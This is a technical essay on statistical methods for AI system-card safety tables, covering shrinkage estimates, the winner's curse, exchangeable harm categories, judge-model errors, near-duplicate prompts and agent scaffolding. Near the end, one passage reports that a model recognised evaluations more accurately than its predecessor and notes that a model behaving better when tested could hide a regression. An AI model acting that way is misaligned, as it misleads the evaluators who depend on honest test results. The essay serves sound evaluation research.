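Whether to adjust a shrunk estimate for selection depends on which set of results it should be right for on average. The unadjusted estimate is right on average across many releases, each with new true differences, while the adjusted one is right on average across imagined repeats of a single comparison. Readers of system cards see a series of releases, so the unadjusted estimate is the better default, provided its prior is reasonable.

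### When tau squared is wrong

Suppose each difference has a standard error of 2 points and the mean is known to be 1. The analyst assumes a between-category variance of 4, and so moves every difference halfway to the mean, but the real variance is 1 or 9. The next table gives averages over many sets of twelve categories.

| True tau² | Top category, raw (points) | Top category, shrunk | Top category, true | Ordinary 95% interval covers top | Shrunken 95% interval covers top | Shrunken 95% interval covers, all categories |
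|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 78% | 96% | 99% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 84% | 95% | 95% |
| 9 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 88% | 82% | 88% |

If the categories vary less than the analyst assumes, shrinkage removes only part of the winner's curse, and the shrunken estimate is 1.1 points too high. If they vary more, it is 1.1 points too low. Both errors are smaller than those of the raw difference, which is 2.9 points too high in the first case and 1.8 points too high in the second.

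When the true variance is 9, the shrunken interval's centre is closer on average to the top category's true difference than the ordinary interval's, but the shrunken interval misses that difference more often because it is too narrow for categories that vary this much. This is also the more dangerous mistake for a safety team, since it understates the worst regression.

### Intervals when the prior is an estimate

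An analyst who estimates the prior from the table will make each mistake in some tables. If the true variance is 4 and the analyst estimates the mean and tau² from each set of twelve differences, the nominal 95% intervals cover only about 80% of all the true differences, and about 77% of those in the top category. In roughly one table in ten, the observed differences vary less than expected from noise alone. The estimate of tau² is then zero, and the formula gives intervals of zero width.

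An adjustment by the statistician Carl Morris allows for some of this uncertainty. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2022), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, give it as an extra term in the variance:

2 × (d − m)² × (1 − w)² / (k − 2)

Here w is the shrinkage fraction and k is the number of categories. For category A, treating the mean as known, the term is 2 × 36 × 0.25 / 10 = 1.8. Adding it raises the variance from 2 to 3.8 and widens A's interval from 1.2–6.8 points to 0.2–7.8. For B the term is 0.45. An error in the shrinkage fraction moves the estimates furthest from the mean the most, so the unadjusted interval omits the most uncertainty for the category that the developer selects.

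Armstrong and colleagues mainly address a different weakness, the assumption that true differences follow a bell curve. Shrinkage biases each estimate towards the mean by an amount that depends on the category's unknown true difference. Tau² determines the average squared bias across categories, whatever the distribution of true differences. Given that average, Armstrong and colleagues find the distribution that would make the intervals miss most often, and widen the intervals until they cover 95% of true differences even in that worst case. They also use the data to estimate a limit on how heavy the distribution's tails can be, which makes the intervals narrower.

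Without that limit, the robust interval for A runs from 0.7 to 7.3 points. It is still narrower than the ordinary interval and only a little wider than the standard shrunken one, because the shape of the prior has a limited effect on coverage when the fraction is 0.5. At that fraction, the standard interval would cover at least 93% of true differences on average if tau² were known. This minimum falls to 74% as the fraction approaches zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest 0.3 as the point above which the loss of coverage stays under 5 percentage points.

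For a table of twelve categories, error in tau² is therefore the larger problem, and the robust intervals don't directly account for it. In the worst of 24 simulation settings with 100 effects, the standard intervals' average coverage was about 87% using the true spread of effects and 79% using an estimate. The robust intervals stayed at about 93%. Armstrong and colleagues report coverage close to 95% once there are more than 100 effects, which is more categories than most system cards have.

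Their guarantee also applies to the average over all categories. Even with the correct prior, the standard interval contains the true difference 99% of the time when that difference is 1 point, 78% when it is 5 points and 11% when it is 9 points. Average coverage is 95% because differences of 9 points are very rare. Armstrong and colleagues warn against relying on average coverage to learn the true effect behind the largest observation. Their method extends to all the categories above a fixed cutoff, but not to the single worst one.

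### Online experiments

Companies that run thousands of website tests can check these arguments, because they sometimes repeat a test on new users. In early work at Airbnb, Lee and Shen (2018) estimate the bias in the total effect of all the features a company launches (*Winner's Curse*). This helps in judging a year's work but doesn't correct the estimate for any single feature. Gelman responded in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”* that the company should fit a hierarchical model. Amazon's *Overcoming the winner's curse* proves that shrunken estimates of launched features' effects are unbiased when the company's prior is correct.

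Coey and Cunningham (2019), in *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting*, repeatedly split the data from each of 226 tests of Facebook's News Feed to learn how much to shrink the estimates. They let the shrinkage of one outcome depend on the other outcomes. Their squared prediction error was 44% lower than with the raw estimates and 18% lower than with James-Stein, so James-Stein alone cut the raw estimates' error by about a third.

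The most direct evidence comes from Meta, where Mudd and colleagues analysed 167 experiments that the company had repeated with the same change on a new sample. They estimated the prior from past experiments, which avoids relying on one short table. Ordinary shrinkage uses the same prior variance for every experiment. Their hybrid method replaces it with

[(d − m)² + tau²] / 4

so an extreme result gets a wider prior and shrinks by a smaller fraction. With the constructed example's mean and tau², the prior variance for category A becomes 10, and A's estimate is 5.3 points instead of 4.0. B's estimate falls slightly, from 2.5 to 2.3.

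| Method | Average error against the repeat (thousandths) | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 1.280 | 92% |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 1.121 | 91% |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 | 91% |

Ordinary shrinkage reduced the error by 12% and the hybrid by 21%. The real gains are probably larger, because the repeats were noisy too, so even a perfect estimate would have differed from them. Mudd and colleagues also found that ordinary shrinkage pulled the best results too far towards the mean, as it does in the last row of the tau² table.

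If the 167 experiments had been strongly selected winners, the raw intervals should have covered well under 90%. They covered 92% in the first version of Mudd and colleagues' paper (November 2025), so the comparison mostly tests average accuracy, and these repeats can show only a limited amount about selection.

The hybrid's errors are more acceptable in a safety table because it tends to overstate regressions rather than understate them. If the analyst assumes a tau² of 4, the hybrid overstates the regression in the top category by an average of 1.3 points when the true tau² is 1, 0.6 when it is 4 and 0.1 when it is 9. Ordinary shrinkage is unbiased when the true tau² is 4 but understates the regression by 1.1 points when it is 9. A team that worries about missing regressions should prefer the hybrid unless it trusts its value of tau².

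Mudd and colleagues' simulations in March 2026 point to another risk, which they call hidden selection. Suppose a company launches a change only if it improves both clicks and revenue, then estimates its effect on revenue alone. When the two true effects are correlated, ordinary shrinkage lowers the revenue estimate too much because it leaves out the good result on clicks. If a safety team writes about category A because the rate rose and experts also found worse transcripts in a separate set of conversations, the shrunk estimate of 4 points is probably too low for the same reason.

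### Genetic associations

Genetic studies test hundreds of thousands of DNA markers for links with a disease, and researchers report only those that pass a strict threshold. Other groups then study the same links, which provides many checks on the first estimates. Yekutieli describes a 2003 analysis by Lohmueller and colleagues of 301 studies covering 25 reported associations. For 24 of the associations, the first positive report gave a larger effect than the combined estimate from the remaining studies. If first reports were equally likely to be too high or too low, a result this lopsided would occur less than one time in a million.

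This is strong evidence of overstatement, though some of the overstatement may come from journals preferring striking results. It is not a test of any correction. Geneticists have since proposed several corrections, including an empirical Bayes method by Ferguson and colleagues in 2013 and methods that condition on the association having been significant.

### Retesting flagged categories

Safety developers could build a record like Meta's by retesting flagged categories on new prompts at every release. Before each retest, they would write down the raw, shrunken and hybrid estimates, with an interval for each. They should also retest a few unflagged categories chosen at random. If the flagged categories' scores fall back towards the mean and the others don't change on average, selection is the likely cause. If scores fall in both groups, the new prompts are probably milder.

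Checking tau² would take more than the seven or so retests needed to distinguish the raw predictions from the shrunken ones. In the two wrong cases above, the shrunken estimate for the top category is off by 1.1 points, and a developer would need between 30 and 45 retests of top categories for an 80% chance of detecting the error. Checking coverage would take even more. If the true variance were 9, noise in the retests would hide many of the misses, and the 95% prediction ranges would still contain about 91% of the new results. Detecting that shortfall would take more than 200 retests, so several developers would have to pool their data.

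A team has to record every retest. If it keeps retesting a category until the result looks acceptable and publishes only the last run, it recreates Yekutieli's fixed case, and the published number will understate the regression.

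## Are safety categories alike enough to inform each other?

Shrinkage lets the results on self-harm and elections change the estimate for fraud. The same issue arises in brain research. *Simultaneous inference* (2008) compares scans of six dyslexic children with scans of six others at more than 15,000 locations, and considers whether to analyse the front and back of the brain together or separately. Kass (2010), responding in *Comment* to Efron's later use of that example, finds no fault in the logic of borrowing evidence, but writes that the difficulty is "the unclear relevance of the related evidence". In a safety table, that relevance depends on an assumption called exchangeability.

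### What exchangeability requires

The true differences are exchangeable if, before anyone sees the results, every ordering of the categories from best to worst is equally likely. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains this another way. If the twelve true differences are exchangeable, seeing them without the category names doesn't help an analyst guess which difference belongs to which category.

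Exchangeable categories can still differ enormously. Fraud may get 9 points worse while self-harm improves, as long as nobody could have predicted which category would get worse. Bornkamp, Best and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian shrinkage methods for routine estimation of subgroup treatment effects*, report that non-statisticians sometimes think exchangeability means that all effects are equal. Some also began to doubt exchangeability after seeing scattered results from a small trial, even when the intervals were wide and overlapped. But exchangeability describes what people know before they see the data, and noise alone will scatter the results.

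The FDA's example of a failure is a cancer drug that targets a particular molecule. Doctors expect it to work better in patients whose tumours have that molecule, so the two orderings aren't equally likely. AI developers often have similar knowledge. If they trained the new model specifically on self-harm, that category has probably changed more than the others, and probably for the better. If they loosened the refusal rule, they should expect more harmful responses in the categories that rule covers.

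The old model's score also helps predict the change, because it limits how much a category can improve. A category in which the old model was already 99.9% harmless can't improve by 2 points, but it can get 2 points worse. Such high scores are common. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on one safety benchmark. Working in log odds reduces this problem.

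The number of prompts in a category can be a clue to the true difference between models, because developers may write more prompts for categories that worry them. Since more prompts also mean smaller standard errors, this could violate the usual shrinkage formula's assumption that true differences are unrelated to standard errors.

### How little twelve categories say about the spread

Even if the categories are exchangeable, the analyst has to estimate tau². The interval of 0 to 19 given earlier comes from the Q-profile method, which *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analyses* (2019) describes. The method keeps every value of tau² that the data don't reject:

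1. Add up the squared distances of the observed differences from their mean, which gives 88.
2. Pick a candidate tau² and divide 88 by tau² + 4, the variance that this candidate predicts.
3. Keep the candidate if the result lies between 3.8 and 21.9, the range that would contain it in 95% of tables if the candidate were right.

A tau² just above 0 gives 21.9 and a tau² of 19 gives 3.8, so A's estimate could be anywhere from about 1 to 6 points.

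Adding categories narrows this range slowly. With 60 independent categories and the same observed variance, A's estimate would still range from 2.8 to 5.0 points. More prompts per category also narrow it, because the prior then matters less. With twelve categories of 800 prompts each, the standard error would be 1 point. If the observed variance were 5, which again implies a tau² of 4, A's estimate would range from 4.6 to 6.6 points.

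A Bayesian analyst can put a prior on tau and average over its possible values. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* often uses a half-normal prior, the right half of a bell curve centred on zero. It cautions that a handful of subgroups is typically too few to inform tau. In the constructed example, A's estimate is 2.5 points when the half-normal prior has a scale of 1 point, 3.4 when the scale is 2 and 3.8 when it is 4. *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (2016) describes the same problem with small numbers of trials, and suggests an informative prior where solid information about the variation exists.

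### When one category stands apart

Most of the evidence that the true differences vary comes from category A itself. The observed differences in the other eleven categories have a mean of 0.45 and a variance of 4.87, barely more than the 4 that noise alone would produce, so a prior fitted to them has a tau² of only 0.87. Under this prior, observed differences have a standard deviation of 2.2 points (√4.87), which puts category A about 3 standard deviations, or 6.5 points, above the mean. Shrinkage keeps 18% of that distance (0.87/4.87), giving A an estimate of 1.6 points, compared with 4.0 when the prior is fitted to all twelve categories.

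A could stand out by three standard deviations by chance, because it is the largest of twelve differences and the other eleven give only a rough idea of the spread. Grubbs' test, a standard check for outliers, allows for both. If all the observed differences came from one bell curve, the top category would stand out at least this much in about one table in ten. The table is therefore not enough to tell whether A is the upper end of an ordinary spread or a separate kind of failure.

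The next table keeps A at 7 points and the mean of the others at 0.45, and changes only how much the others vary.

| Variance of the other eleven | A's distance from them (standard deviations) | A's estimate, prior from the other eleven | A's estimate, prior from all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 4.87 (the example) | 3.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.7 |

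When the other categories agree closely, A stands out more clearly, yet its estimate is lower. This is because tau² is small, so the formula treats nearly all of A's distance from the mean as noise. An estimate of 1.6 points implies that noise added 5.4 points, or 2.7 standard errors, which happens less than once in 250 tests. Under the model, this is still more likely than a true difference of 7 points, which would be seven standard deviations from the mean of the model's bell curve.

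If A is a real outlier, Efron and Morris's cap on how far shrinkage can move an estimate limits the resulting error without changing the prior. The remedies below change the prior.

### Groups and known causes

A developer can shrink each category towards the mean of a group of related ones, for instance with fraud and hacking in one group and self-harm and eating disorders in another. Exchangeability is easier to defend within such a group, but there are fewer categories from which to estimate the spread. For a group of four categories with an observed variance of 8, the interval for tau² runs from 0 to 107. A common compromise is to give each group its own mean but estimate one tau² for all of them.

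The choice of groups also affects the estimates. If the formula moves each difference halfway to its group's mean, A's estimate is 5.5 points when A is grouped with B, C and D, and 3.6 points when it is grouped with J, K and L. The developer should therefore choose the groups before seeing the results.

When a developer knows why some categories should differ, it can include those reasons in a regression model. The FDA suggests including all known causes, after which it may be reasonable to treat the remaining differences as exchangeable. For example, a developer who loosened the refusal rule for four categories would add a term for those four. Each category's estimate then shrinks towards the value the regression predicts for it, as in the language-model study by Fogliato and colleagues.

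If the known cause affects only one category, the prediction for that category is its own result, so its estimate doesn't shrink at all. Suppose the developer had changed its training only in category A's area. A would keep its 7 points, and B's estimate would fall from 2.5 to 1.1, because only the eleven categories other than A would determine the prior. Leaving A unshrunk is reasonable if the developer wrote down the reason before the test, since A would then have been chosen in advance, but not if someone thought of the reason after seeing the 7 points.

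### Priors that allow for outliers

Evaluators often know that some safeguard might break, but not which one. A mixture prior can express this by combining a narrow bell curve for ordinary categories with a wide one for outliers. Suppose the narrow curve is fitted to the other eleven categories, and the wide one has the same mean and a standard deviation of 6 points. The estimates then depend on how common outliers are.

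| Assumed share of outliers | Chance that A is an outlier | A's estimate (points) | B's estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 65% | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 81% | 5.4 | 1.6 |

Each estimate for A averages the values expected under two explanations. If A is an ordinary category that had bad luck, its true difference is probably near 1.6 points, and if it is an outlier, the difference is probably near 6.3. The estimate for B shrinks more than under the normal model because B is close enough to the other categories to be an ordinary one.

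Twelve categories are too few to show how common outliers are. Even if the developer knew that exactly one of the twelve was an outlier, the 95% interval for the underlying share of outliers would run from 0.2% to 38%.

With more data, an analyst can estimate the whole shape of the prior. Stephens (2016), in *False discovery rates*, models the prior as a spike at zero plus many bell curves of different widths, all centred on zero. The analyst fixes the widths in advance and estimates each curve's weight from the data. The main assumption is that the prior has a single peak, so small effects are more common than large ones. *A practical guide to methods controlling false discoveries in computational biology* found only a slight rise in false discoveries when this assumption was wrong.

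Stephens tested the method on sets of 1,000 effects, far more than any safety table contains. *Feature-specific inference for penalized regression using local false discovery rates* (2018) reports that when nearly all effects are zero, the method often concludes that all of them are, especially in small samples. In Stephens's simulations with skewed effects, the lower 95% bounds for significant positive effects held only about 85% of the time with symmetric priors, and 92% with a version that allowed asymmetry. Safety differences could easily be skewed if training damages safeguards by larger amounts than it improves them.

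Stephens also recommends reporting the local false sign rate, the probability that an effect's estimated direction is wrong, because it is less sensitive to the prior than the probability that the effect is exactly zero. For category A, the rate is about 2% or less under every prior in the table above, so A fairly clearly got worse, but the estimated size of the change ranges from 2.8 to 5.4 points depending on the prior.

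### Learning the prior from earlier releases

If a developer had ten earlier tables of twelve categories, with the same average variance as the example, the range for A's estimate would narrow from 1–6 points to 3.2–4.7. This assumes the true spread is the same at every release.

The same records can test exchangeability. If every category is equally likely to come out worst, the chance that any category comes out worst in five or more of ten releases is below 1%. A category with that record needs its own prediction, unless its results are noisier because it has fewer prompts.

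Old releases may also be poor guides to a new one. Companies that borrow data from earlier trials face a similar problem, and the FDA asks them to consider how recent and relevant the data are and to choose their sources by rules set in advance, so that they can't pick the favourable ones. One method it describes mixes a prior based on past trials with a vague one. If the new data conflict with the past trials, the vague prior gets more weight and the estimates shrink less. A developer could do the same when a release involves a new training method.

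### Which safety results move together

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on which safety results belong in the same group. It uses responses from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Item response theory, which comes from human testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the test-takers are language models and the right answers are safe responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used the 134 models with complete scores to look for common factors behind the eight abilities.

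One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The paper calls the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but treats only the existence of at least two as a robust finding. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both consist of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had a correlation of about -0.7 with a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.

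It is better not to shrink every row of a safety evaluation towards one mean, because results in different categories can move in opposite directions. If a new model refuses less, its results on harmful requests will probably get worse while its results on harmless ones improve. The mean change across all rows could then be near zero, and shrinking towards it would make both changes look smaller than they are. Harmful requests, unnecessary refusals and truthfulness should each be a separate group with its own mean.

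However, a benchmark's stated purpose doesn't always predict its group. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer also test whether models refuse harmful requests, but neither belongs to the refusal-strictness factor. AdvBench instead pairs with a health benchmark in the contextual-harm factor. These are the only two of the eight benchmarks that grade responses by matching strings of text, so the grading method might explain part of that factor.

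The study's larger limitation is that it compares the scores of many different models, whereas a safety table contains differences between two versions. Suppose a shared factor accounts for 89% of the variance on each of two benchmarks, so that their scores have a correlation of 0.89. Two successive models from one developer may be almost equally strict, so the shared factor may contribute much less to the changes between versions. If it contributes only a tenth as much variance to those changes, and the benchmark-specific parts contribute as much as before, the changes have a correlation of only 0.45. The study also provides little evidence about categories within a benchmark, such as fraud and self-harm. Its published data include successive versions of several models, such as GLM-4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, so researchers could measure how the changes correlate.

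### Subgroups in clinical trials

Drug regulators already shrink results for subgroups of patients. *Use of Bayesian Hierarchical Models in the Presentation of Subgroup Analyses* (Rothmann, 2021) describes the FDA's analysis of a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide in four regions. The hazard ratio compares the rate of heart attacks and similar events on the drug with the rate on placebo, so a value below 1 favours the drug. Shrinkage moved the ratio from 0.62 to 0.80 in Asia, which had the least precise result, and from 1.01 to 0.94 in North America.

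The FDA also uses shrinkage in Drug Trials Snapshots, its public summaries of new drugs. In a trial of the arthritis drug upadacitinib, 5 of 15 Black patients responded to upadacitinib and 5 of 11 to the older treatment. The raw difference favours the older treatment by 12 percentage points, but the shrunken estimate favours upadacitinib by 6, with an interval from -32 to 43. A shrunken safety table could likewise show an improvement in a category where the measured rate got worse.

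Bornkamp and colleagues tested whether shrinkage helps predict new data by fitting each method to one trial and predicting the subgroup results of similar trials of the same drug. In preliminary results from three such sets of trials, the normal hierarchical model always did better than either the separate subgroup estimates or the overall effect. Models with a horseshoe prior, whose heavy tails leave a few large effects mostly intact while most effects shrink almost to zero, did better than the normal model in one set but worse than the separate estimates in another.

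They also heard from non-statisticians that "shrinkage" can sound like a deliberate attempt to make results look consistent. A developer that shrinks its own regressions is even more likely to raise that suspicion, which is another reason to choose the prior before running the test.

*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* provides the most relevant evidence on outliers. One of its simulated drugs worked well overall but had no effect in a subgroup containing 30% of the patients. This subgroup ranked worst in 51% of trials using the raw estimates and in 63% to 67% using the shrunken ones. Shrinkage helped because it moved the estimates for small, noisy subgroups that looked bad by chance closer to the average. It cannot improve rankings this way in a safety table where all the standard errors are equal.

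Shrinkage also gave better intervals for whichever subgroup looked worst. They contained the true effect in 89% to 93% of trials, compared with 81% for the raw intervals. But for the subgroup in which the drug truly failed, the shrunken estimates averaged a 9% to 21% reduction in risk, and their intervals contained the true effect 73% to 93% of the time, depending on the prior, compared with 95% for the raw intervals.

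Both results can hold because the worst-looking subgroup is often not the one in which the drug failed. A horseshoe prior helped only slightly in this simulation, finding the failed subgroup in 65% of trials compared with 62% for a normal prior in the same model.

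## How much of a difference is sampling noise?

The methods described so far all start from the standard error, treating category A's 7 points as a true difference plus a chance error of about 2 points. Those 2 points cover only the variation from drawing new prompts of the same kind and having both models answer again. Other errors can be just as large. The judge model may misgrade answers written in the new model's style. The fraud prompts may all concern phishing emails, or include dozens of near-copies. The developer may have tested the old model months earlier, with a different system prompt, different agent software or an older set of prompts. The new model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with users.

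Writing more prompts of the same kind doesn't remove most of these errors. The true difference, as defined here, includes a judge's consistent mistakes, so even a perfect estimate of that difference could be wrong about whether users will get more harmful responses.

### Errors in one category and errors in all of them

How a judge's error affects a safety table depends on whether it varies between categories. A judge might be too harsh on the new model's answers about drugs and too lenient on its answers about fraud. These errors spread out the observed differences, just as sampling noise does, so the analyst should add their variance to the squared standard error before shrinking.

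| Extra error, standard deviation (points) | Noise variance | Estimated tau² | Shrunk estimate for A (points) | Ordinary 95% interval for A | Bonferroni threshold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.1 to 10.9 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 3.3 | 2.6 to 11.4 | 6.4 |
| 1.5 | 6.25 | 1.75 | 2.3 | 2.1 to 11.9 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 to 12.5 | 8.1 |

With 2 points of extra error, noise accounts for all of the variance in the table. The estimate of tau² is zero and every category's estimate shrinks to 1 point, so A, which measured 7 points worse, gets the same estimate as J, which measured 2 points better. Tau² could still be as high as about 15, so the twelve categories may have changed by different amounts, but we can no longer separate real variation from error using this table. Quadrupling the number of prompts would lower the total error only from 2.8 to 2.2 points.

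Suppose instead that the judge is 1 point harsher on the new model in every category. All twelve observed differences are then 1 point too high, and so is their mean. Without the bias, A's observed difference would be 6 points, the mean would be zero and A's shrunken estimate would be 3.0 instead of 4.0, so shrinking towards the mean keeps the whole bias. Shrinking towards zero would remove about half of it, but also about half of any real change that all categories share. Readers can't detect the bias from the table, because adding 1 point to every row leaves the spread unchanged.

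An error shared across categories can mislead a developer about whether the new model is worse overall, but it doesn't affect which category looks worst. Errors particular to a category can make the wrong one look worst, though they largely average out across the table.

Shared errors also undermine corrections for multiple comparisons. Bonferroni and Holm allow for any correlation between categories, but only if each category's p-value is right. If the two models are equally safe and the judge is 1 point harsher on the new one, the chance of at least one apparent regression rises from 26% to 59% without a correction, and from 2.5% to 10% with Bonferroni. More prompts make this worse, because they lower the threshold for flagging a regression while the bias stays the same. With 3,200 prompts per category, Bonferroni would flag at least one regression in 92% of such tables. Max-T doesn't fix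 this, because every resample reuses the same verdicts.

An analyst who knows how much a judge's harshness tends to vary can include that variation in the standard error, but the categories' errors are still correlated. If the shared error is as large as the sampling noise, the correlation is 0.5. At the uncorrected 5% level, false regressions appear in 16% of tables, compared with 26% if the errors were independent, but the affected tables contain 1.9 of them on average instead of 1.1. Five apparent regressions in one system card may therefore have a single cause, so they don't count as five separate pieces of evidence.

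### Judges that misgrade

A judge can miss a harmful response or flag a harmless one, so

measured rate = harmful share × detection rate + harmless share × false-alarm rate

If the judge makes each mistake equally often for both models, subtracting their rates gives

measured difference = real difference × (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a judge detects 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones for both models, it makes every difference between them 15% too small but can't reverse any. It can reverse a difference only if its error rates differ between the models. Suppose that 5% of each model's responses in category A are harmful and the judge detects 90% of them, but wrongly flags 1% of the old model's harmless responses and 8% of the new model's. The measured rates are then 5.5% and 12.1%, close to the 5.5% and 12.5% in the example, although the models are equally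 safe.

False alarms matter most when harm is rare. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compares a safety grader with human labels on 5,000 response decisions. Humans found harm in 146 cases. The grader flagged 303, of which only 70 matched the human labels. About half of the false alarms were in violence, and nearly half of the misses were in sexual content.

The choice of judge matters more in some categories than in others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same responses from one model. The judges' verdicts were fairly close on violence but not on advice in regulated fields such as finance, where Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by marking most responses unsafe.

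A comparison cancels part of this error if the judge treats both models alike. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each version to grade the same responses from six models to 400 HarmBench requests. The wording alone moved DeepSeek V3's harmful rate from 13.3% to 37.5%. The rate moved by 39.6 points on copyright requests, by at most 5.4 points in every other category, and not at all on harassment.

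Across the twelve versions, the harmful rate varied by 18.6 points for GLM-5 and by 17.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The difference between them varied by only 9 points, from GLM-5 looking 7.2 points worse to looking 1.8 points better. The standard deviation of that difference is 2.4 points, slightly more than the 2 points that removed all the estimated variation from the constructed example. Most single categories would probably show less variation, since copyright made up a quarter of the requests. Zhang had no human labels to determine which wording is right, and in this pair the judge also graded its own responses. Using the same judge instructions for both models cancels much of the variation, but a developer loses that benefit by taking the old model's rate from an earlier system card that used different instructions.

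*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a judge reversed the ranking of two models. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen, with a 95% interval from 7.9 to 17.3 points. Mistral Large was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The study measured accuracy rather than harm, but a safety judge whose error rates differ between models would distort comparisons in the same way.

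### Narrow and repeated prompts

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) examines noise at each stage of a safety evaluation, from the choice of prompts to the grading. Commonly used sets of harmful prompts have only 100 to 500 items, and some researchers test on as few as 40 of them, often without explaining how they chose them. With 150 prompts, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% interval from 42% to 58%. Beyer and colleagues expect the real uncertainty to be much higher, because users' prompts won't follow the same simple distribution as the popular sets, which consist mainly of short English requests with a repetitive structure.

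Clustered standard errors account for near-duplicate prompts, but only if the developer knows which ones belong together. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer the groups from the text. Their software represents the meaning of each prompt as a list of numbers and groups prompts with similar lists. A Bayesian model then gives each group a single success rate, averages these rates with equal weight and accounts for uncertainty about the number of groups. On four sets of attack prompts, treating the prompts as independent overstated their effective number by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Correcting a twofold overcount would be enough to raise the noise variance in the constructed example to 8 and bring tau² to zero.

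The method also changes the estimates, because a group of 40 near-copies counts no more than a single unusual prompt. For one set of attacks, which tries to make a model produce terminal control codes, the raw success rates were 31% against the small model Mamba and 21% against the similar-sized Pythia. Automatic grouping changed these rates to 25–26% and 24%. Grouping by hand changed them to 20% and 23%, reversing the order of the two models.

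This reversal is weak evidence that Pythia is the less safe model. On these attacks, the hand-made groups predicted held-out results slightly less well than the automatic ones. Equal weighting is also a choice, and a developer might prefer to weight each method by how often attackers use it. The model's intervals are even narrower than the ordinary ones for this set, because they cover only the groups in the test and omit the uncertainty about groups that a new set of prompts would add.

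### System prompts, agent software and recognised tests

Beyer and colleagues also ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B under several reasonable settings. With a system prompt, the attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of requests, depending on details such as the model's numerical precision and the template that formats the conversation. Removing the system prompt lowered the rate from 77% to 47%. A developer who tested an old model with a system prompt and a new one without could see what looks like a 30-point improvement.

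Agent software can have similar effects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a preregistered study, collected 62,808 responses from six models and analysed 60,112 of them. The models answered questions from four benchmarks, on social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (flattering the user's opinions) and refusing the right requests. They answered both directly and through three kinds of agent software. One let the model reason in steps and call simple tools, another added a critic, and the third split each question into parts and combined the answers. The tool-using and critic versions each lowered the share of safe responses by 0.8 percentage points on average, while splitting the questions lowered it by 7.3 points.

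The average doesn't show how much the models differed. On sycophancy, splitting the questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%, which cut Claude's lead from 38 points to 2.4. The software often dropped the multiple-choice options when it passed on the parts of a question. Much of the apparent loss of safety on two other benchmarks came from this omission, since restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the lost safety score for four of five models.

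In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same 70 sycophancy questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 57% to 42% on multiple choice and lost 60% to 75% on open-ended. That 30-point swing is about 2.6 standard errors if each question counts once. It is also the largest swing among ten pairs of models, so the winner's curse applies to it. A judge model graded the open-ended answers, while a fixed rule scored the multiple-choice ones, so part of the swing may come from grading.

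Simple mistakes can matter as much as design choices. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses because the provider had answered with Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, and found a software bug that had created a false gap of 48 points. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post about the same study, recounts that government institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore got different results when they ran one mathematics test on the same model. They traced the differences to token limits and to how their software read the answers. The way users reach a model can also matter. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* found accuracy gaps of only 2 to 3 points between ChatGPT's website and its API, but on one benchmark the gap reversed when web search was on.

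The effect of a model recognising a test is harder to correct for. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.8, when asked, distinguished evaluations from real use with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 4.7. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, better recognition alone would lower its measured rate of harmful responses and could hide a regression. The effect could also vary between categories, since some prompts look more artificial than others.

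### Which errors could reverse a difference

The four reversals above have different causes and sizes.

| What changed | Comparison | One measurement (points) | The other (points) | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge instructions (Zhang) | Harmful rate, GLM-5 minus Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2 | -1.8 | 9 |
| Weight on near-copies (Llewellyn and colleagues) | Attack success, Mamba minus Pythia | 10 | -3 | 13 |
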